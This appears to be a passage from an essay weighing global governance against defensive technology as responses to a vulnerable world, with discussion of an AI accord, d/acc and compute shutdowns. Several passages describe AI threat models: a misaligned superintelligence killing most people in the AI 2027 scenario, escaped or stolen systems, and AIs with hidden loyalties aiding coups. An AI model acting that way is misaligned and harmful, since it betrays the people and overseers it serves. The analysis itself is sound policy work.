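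At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A government task force also has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from its announcement on 4 October, the task force's report is due around the beginning of February.

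The accord could reduce the chance that a latecomer begins as an escaped or stolen system from one of these six companies. It does nothing about developers who haven't signed, and it sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

Without a world authority, warnings can spread unevenly, as a discovery in late 2026 shows. AI companies privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The National Security Agency then urged government agencies and businesses to move to stronger encryption immediately, although officials said in another statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The incumbents seem to have found a danger before attackers used it. But people all over the world rely on the same encryption, and governments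 that don't know the details have to decide how far to trust an American intelligence agency. Giving all those governments the details would make it easier to coordinate a repair, but would also make a leak more likely.

Others want to slow AI development itself. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it could be safe and the public strongly supports building it. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and that researchers would have to leave the "default path". In response, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development.

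A pause in one country could shorten the incumbents' lead, because it would slow the incumbents there but not a latecomer elsewhere. If everyone paused for a year, the lead would stay the same, but people would have another year to install general defences such as air filters. A global pause would therefore help with the latecomer problem mainly if people used the time well, and it would require much of the same international enforcement as a treaty.

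### Making defence win instead

People could try to develop defences good enough that nobody needs to police the whole world, instead of strengthening global governance. One approach is Bostrom's differential technological development (slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones). It makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order of invention matters. A delay can also help if societies are becoming better at handling dangerous inventions.

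Bostrom would speed up disease monitoring, air filtration and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. He would be cautious about machines that make DNA, and suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to customers, rather than the machines being sold to everyone. Researchers, funders and investors can set these priorities without waiting for a treaty. But many technologies are useful for both attack and defence, and their effects are hard to predict.

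Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, developed a related idea called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants faster progress in protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. Where defence is easy, people need less protection from a central power and have less reason to fear one. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to conquer and have helped it govern itself in a decentralized way.

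Buterin applied this to AI in a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI almost unlimited powers while people's defences hardly improve. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that people with such medicine should be much harder to kill with a disease. They could also have cleaner air, instruments that detect new pathogens quickly, more secure software, and AIs of their own to protect them from manipulation. He therefore doubts that safety depends on one trustworthy country or company staying far ahead of everyone else.

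Buterin's reply is even stronger if aligned AIs came first, because they would have had time to develop these defences. But the defences must also be installed, and closing a vulnerability in biology can take years. A laboratory could discover a cure in 2029 while most buildings still had poor ventilation. So he is right that *AI 2027* underestimates what defenders could invent, but this doesn't show that they could install it in time.

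Defence has the big advantage of working without universal consent. A country that stockpiles masks makes its people safer whatever other countries do, but if only 60 per cent of countries police their laboratories well, an attacker can use the other 40 per cent. Masks and filters also don't give anyone new power to arrest dissidents. Even those who favour strong global governance therefore have good reason to improve defences first.

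Bostrom accepts that differential technological development fails if some dangerous option has no practical defence, and d/acc fails in the same case. A practical defence is one that defenders could pay for and install everywhere it is needed without giving up most of what they want to protect. Moving everyone into sealed shelters, for example, might protect them against some diseases, but it would devastate the economy.

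A few catastrophes without an affordable defence could defeat the strategy. Suppose there are ten easy ways to cause a catastrophe to be discovered, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of having an affordable defence. The chance that all ten have one is only about 35 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, this rises to about 90 per cent. Good defences would still reduce the danger by leaving an attacker fewer options, but people would need some way to prevent attempts to use the remaining ones.

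Buterin accepts that defences may be too slow. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. One way to do this would be to let large AI chips run only if three international bodies signed a new authorization each week. The authorization would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies couldn't use it to favour one country.

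This would be global governance of one important resource, and a partial exit from the semi-anarchic default condition. It is much less intrusive than watching everyone. But a shutdown would also stop many of the aligned AIs working on defences, while a latecomer running on older chips without the lock could continue. If the incumbents already had the advantage, a shutdown might therefore help the latecomer.

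### Tyranny without an outside

Every past tyranny had other countries around it, which could defeat it in war, shelter its exiles or show its people something better. A tyrannical world government would face none of these pressures. Bostrom calls this a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured such a government, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He adds that a world government might seem less legitimate than a national one, become too rigid, or drift from the public interest.

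Suppose the world has ten equally large states, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny in a given decade. On average, 1 per cent of humanity comes under a new tyranny that decade, the same as under a single world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming one. But when one of ten states becomes a tyranny, there are usually nine others that can help its people or at least receive refugees, whereas a tyrannical world government leaves nobody outside to oppose it.

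The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian states have usually become milder when a leader died, or when their people and officials saw that freer countries were doing better. Under a world government there would be no freer countries to compare with, and technology might remove the problem of succession. Caplan's informed guess, made before today's AI existed, was that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

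Advanced AI could make a tyranny last longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AIs could preserve a government's goals almost perfectly for a very long time, because computers can store many copies of the goals and correct any that change, whereas human officials retire, forget and change their minds. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime" if one state gained a monopoly on power.

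The people who direct the incumbents' AIs might also use them to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AIs could replace many of these people. They are especially worried about AIs loyal to a single leader, AIs with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful systems. If there were a strong global authority, such a group might be able to seize power over the whole world just by taking control of the AIs that enforce the authority's rules.

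Alignment alone doesn't prevent this, because the head of a company or government can be one of an AI's legitimate principals one day and attempt a coup the next. Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with a coup and have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. The White House accord would be a natural place to require these checks, but the areas it names are hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems. An auditor could approve a company in all of these areas without checking whether its AIs would help its leaders seize power.

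Effective global governance could also have large benefits besides preventing devastation. Bostrom mentions ending wars between states, reducing military spending and helping with environmental problems. Fewer wars might make tyranny less likely, because governments often take emergency powers in wartime. The net effect on the risk of tyranny therefore depends a great deal on how the governing institution works.

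### Weighing devastation against tyranny

Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is vulnerable, in which case devastation is certain unless someone prevents it. A remedy that prevents half of the devastation reduces the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, a gain of 5 percentage points. If it also raises the risk of an equally bad and lasting tyranny by 5 points, the gain disappears completely. More generally, the remedy breaks even when the rise in the risk of tyranny, t, is:

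t = p × r / w

Here p is the chance that the world is vulnerable, r is the share of the devastation that the remedy prevents, and w is how many times worse lasting tyranny is than devastation. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Rise in the risk of tyranny that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| Original example | 5 points |
| The chance of a vulnerable world is 1 per cent | 0.5 points |
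| The chance of a vulnerable world is 50 per cent | 25 points |
| The remedy prevents 90 per cent of the devastation | 9 points |
| Better defences have already removed 80 per cent of the risk | 1 point |
| Lasting tyranny is half as bad as devastation | 10 points |
| Lasting tyranny is ten times as bad as devastation | 0.5 points |

People dispute all of these inputs. Nielsen thinks superintelligent AI would very probably find recipes for ruin, whereas Thorstad finds the evidence for extreme biological risk thin, so they would choose very different values for p. Those who share Buterin's optimism about defence would expect a global authority to have much less danger left to prevent. The value of r depends on whether inspectors and surveillance would catch a capable AI, and nobody has tested this at anything close to the necessary scale.

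The rise in the risk of tyranny is just as uncertain, and the risk could even fall if, as Bostrom suggests for surveillance, a careful early project prevents a worse one. A critic can answer that if governments created the powers early, the powers would exist for much longer. A rise of 5 percentage points over a century is about 0.05 points a year, far too small to detect from experience. The risk would also be smaller if the authority actually closed after ten years, but it could close only if defences had replaced it by then.

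The value of w depends partly on moral judgment. Most people would survive devastation at Bostrom's threshold, and their descendants might recover within a few generations. A tyranny that lasted for thousands of years could affect far more people, and Caplan suggests that an endless one might be worse than extinction. A low threshold makes the vulnerable world hypothesis more likely to be true, but makes it harder to justify a remedy that might produce permanent tyranny. The remedy is easier to justify for someone who expects devastation to end in extinction, or who cares mainly about people alive today.

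Stronger remedies carry greater risks, so the benefit of each extra power needs to be compared with the risk it adds. With the original 10 per cent chance of a vulnerable world, suppose that a narrow treaty on large computing clusters prevents a tenth of the devastation, or 1 percentage point, and raises the risk of tyranny by 0.1 points. Its net benefit is 0.9 points. A world authority that prevents half of the devastation, or 5 points, and raises the risk of tyranny by 5 points has no net benefit. Replacing the treaty with the authority would reduce the risk of devastation by another 4 points but increase the risk of tyranny by 4.9.
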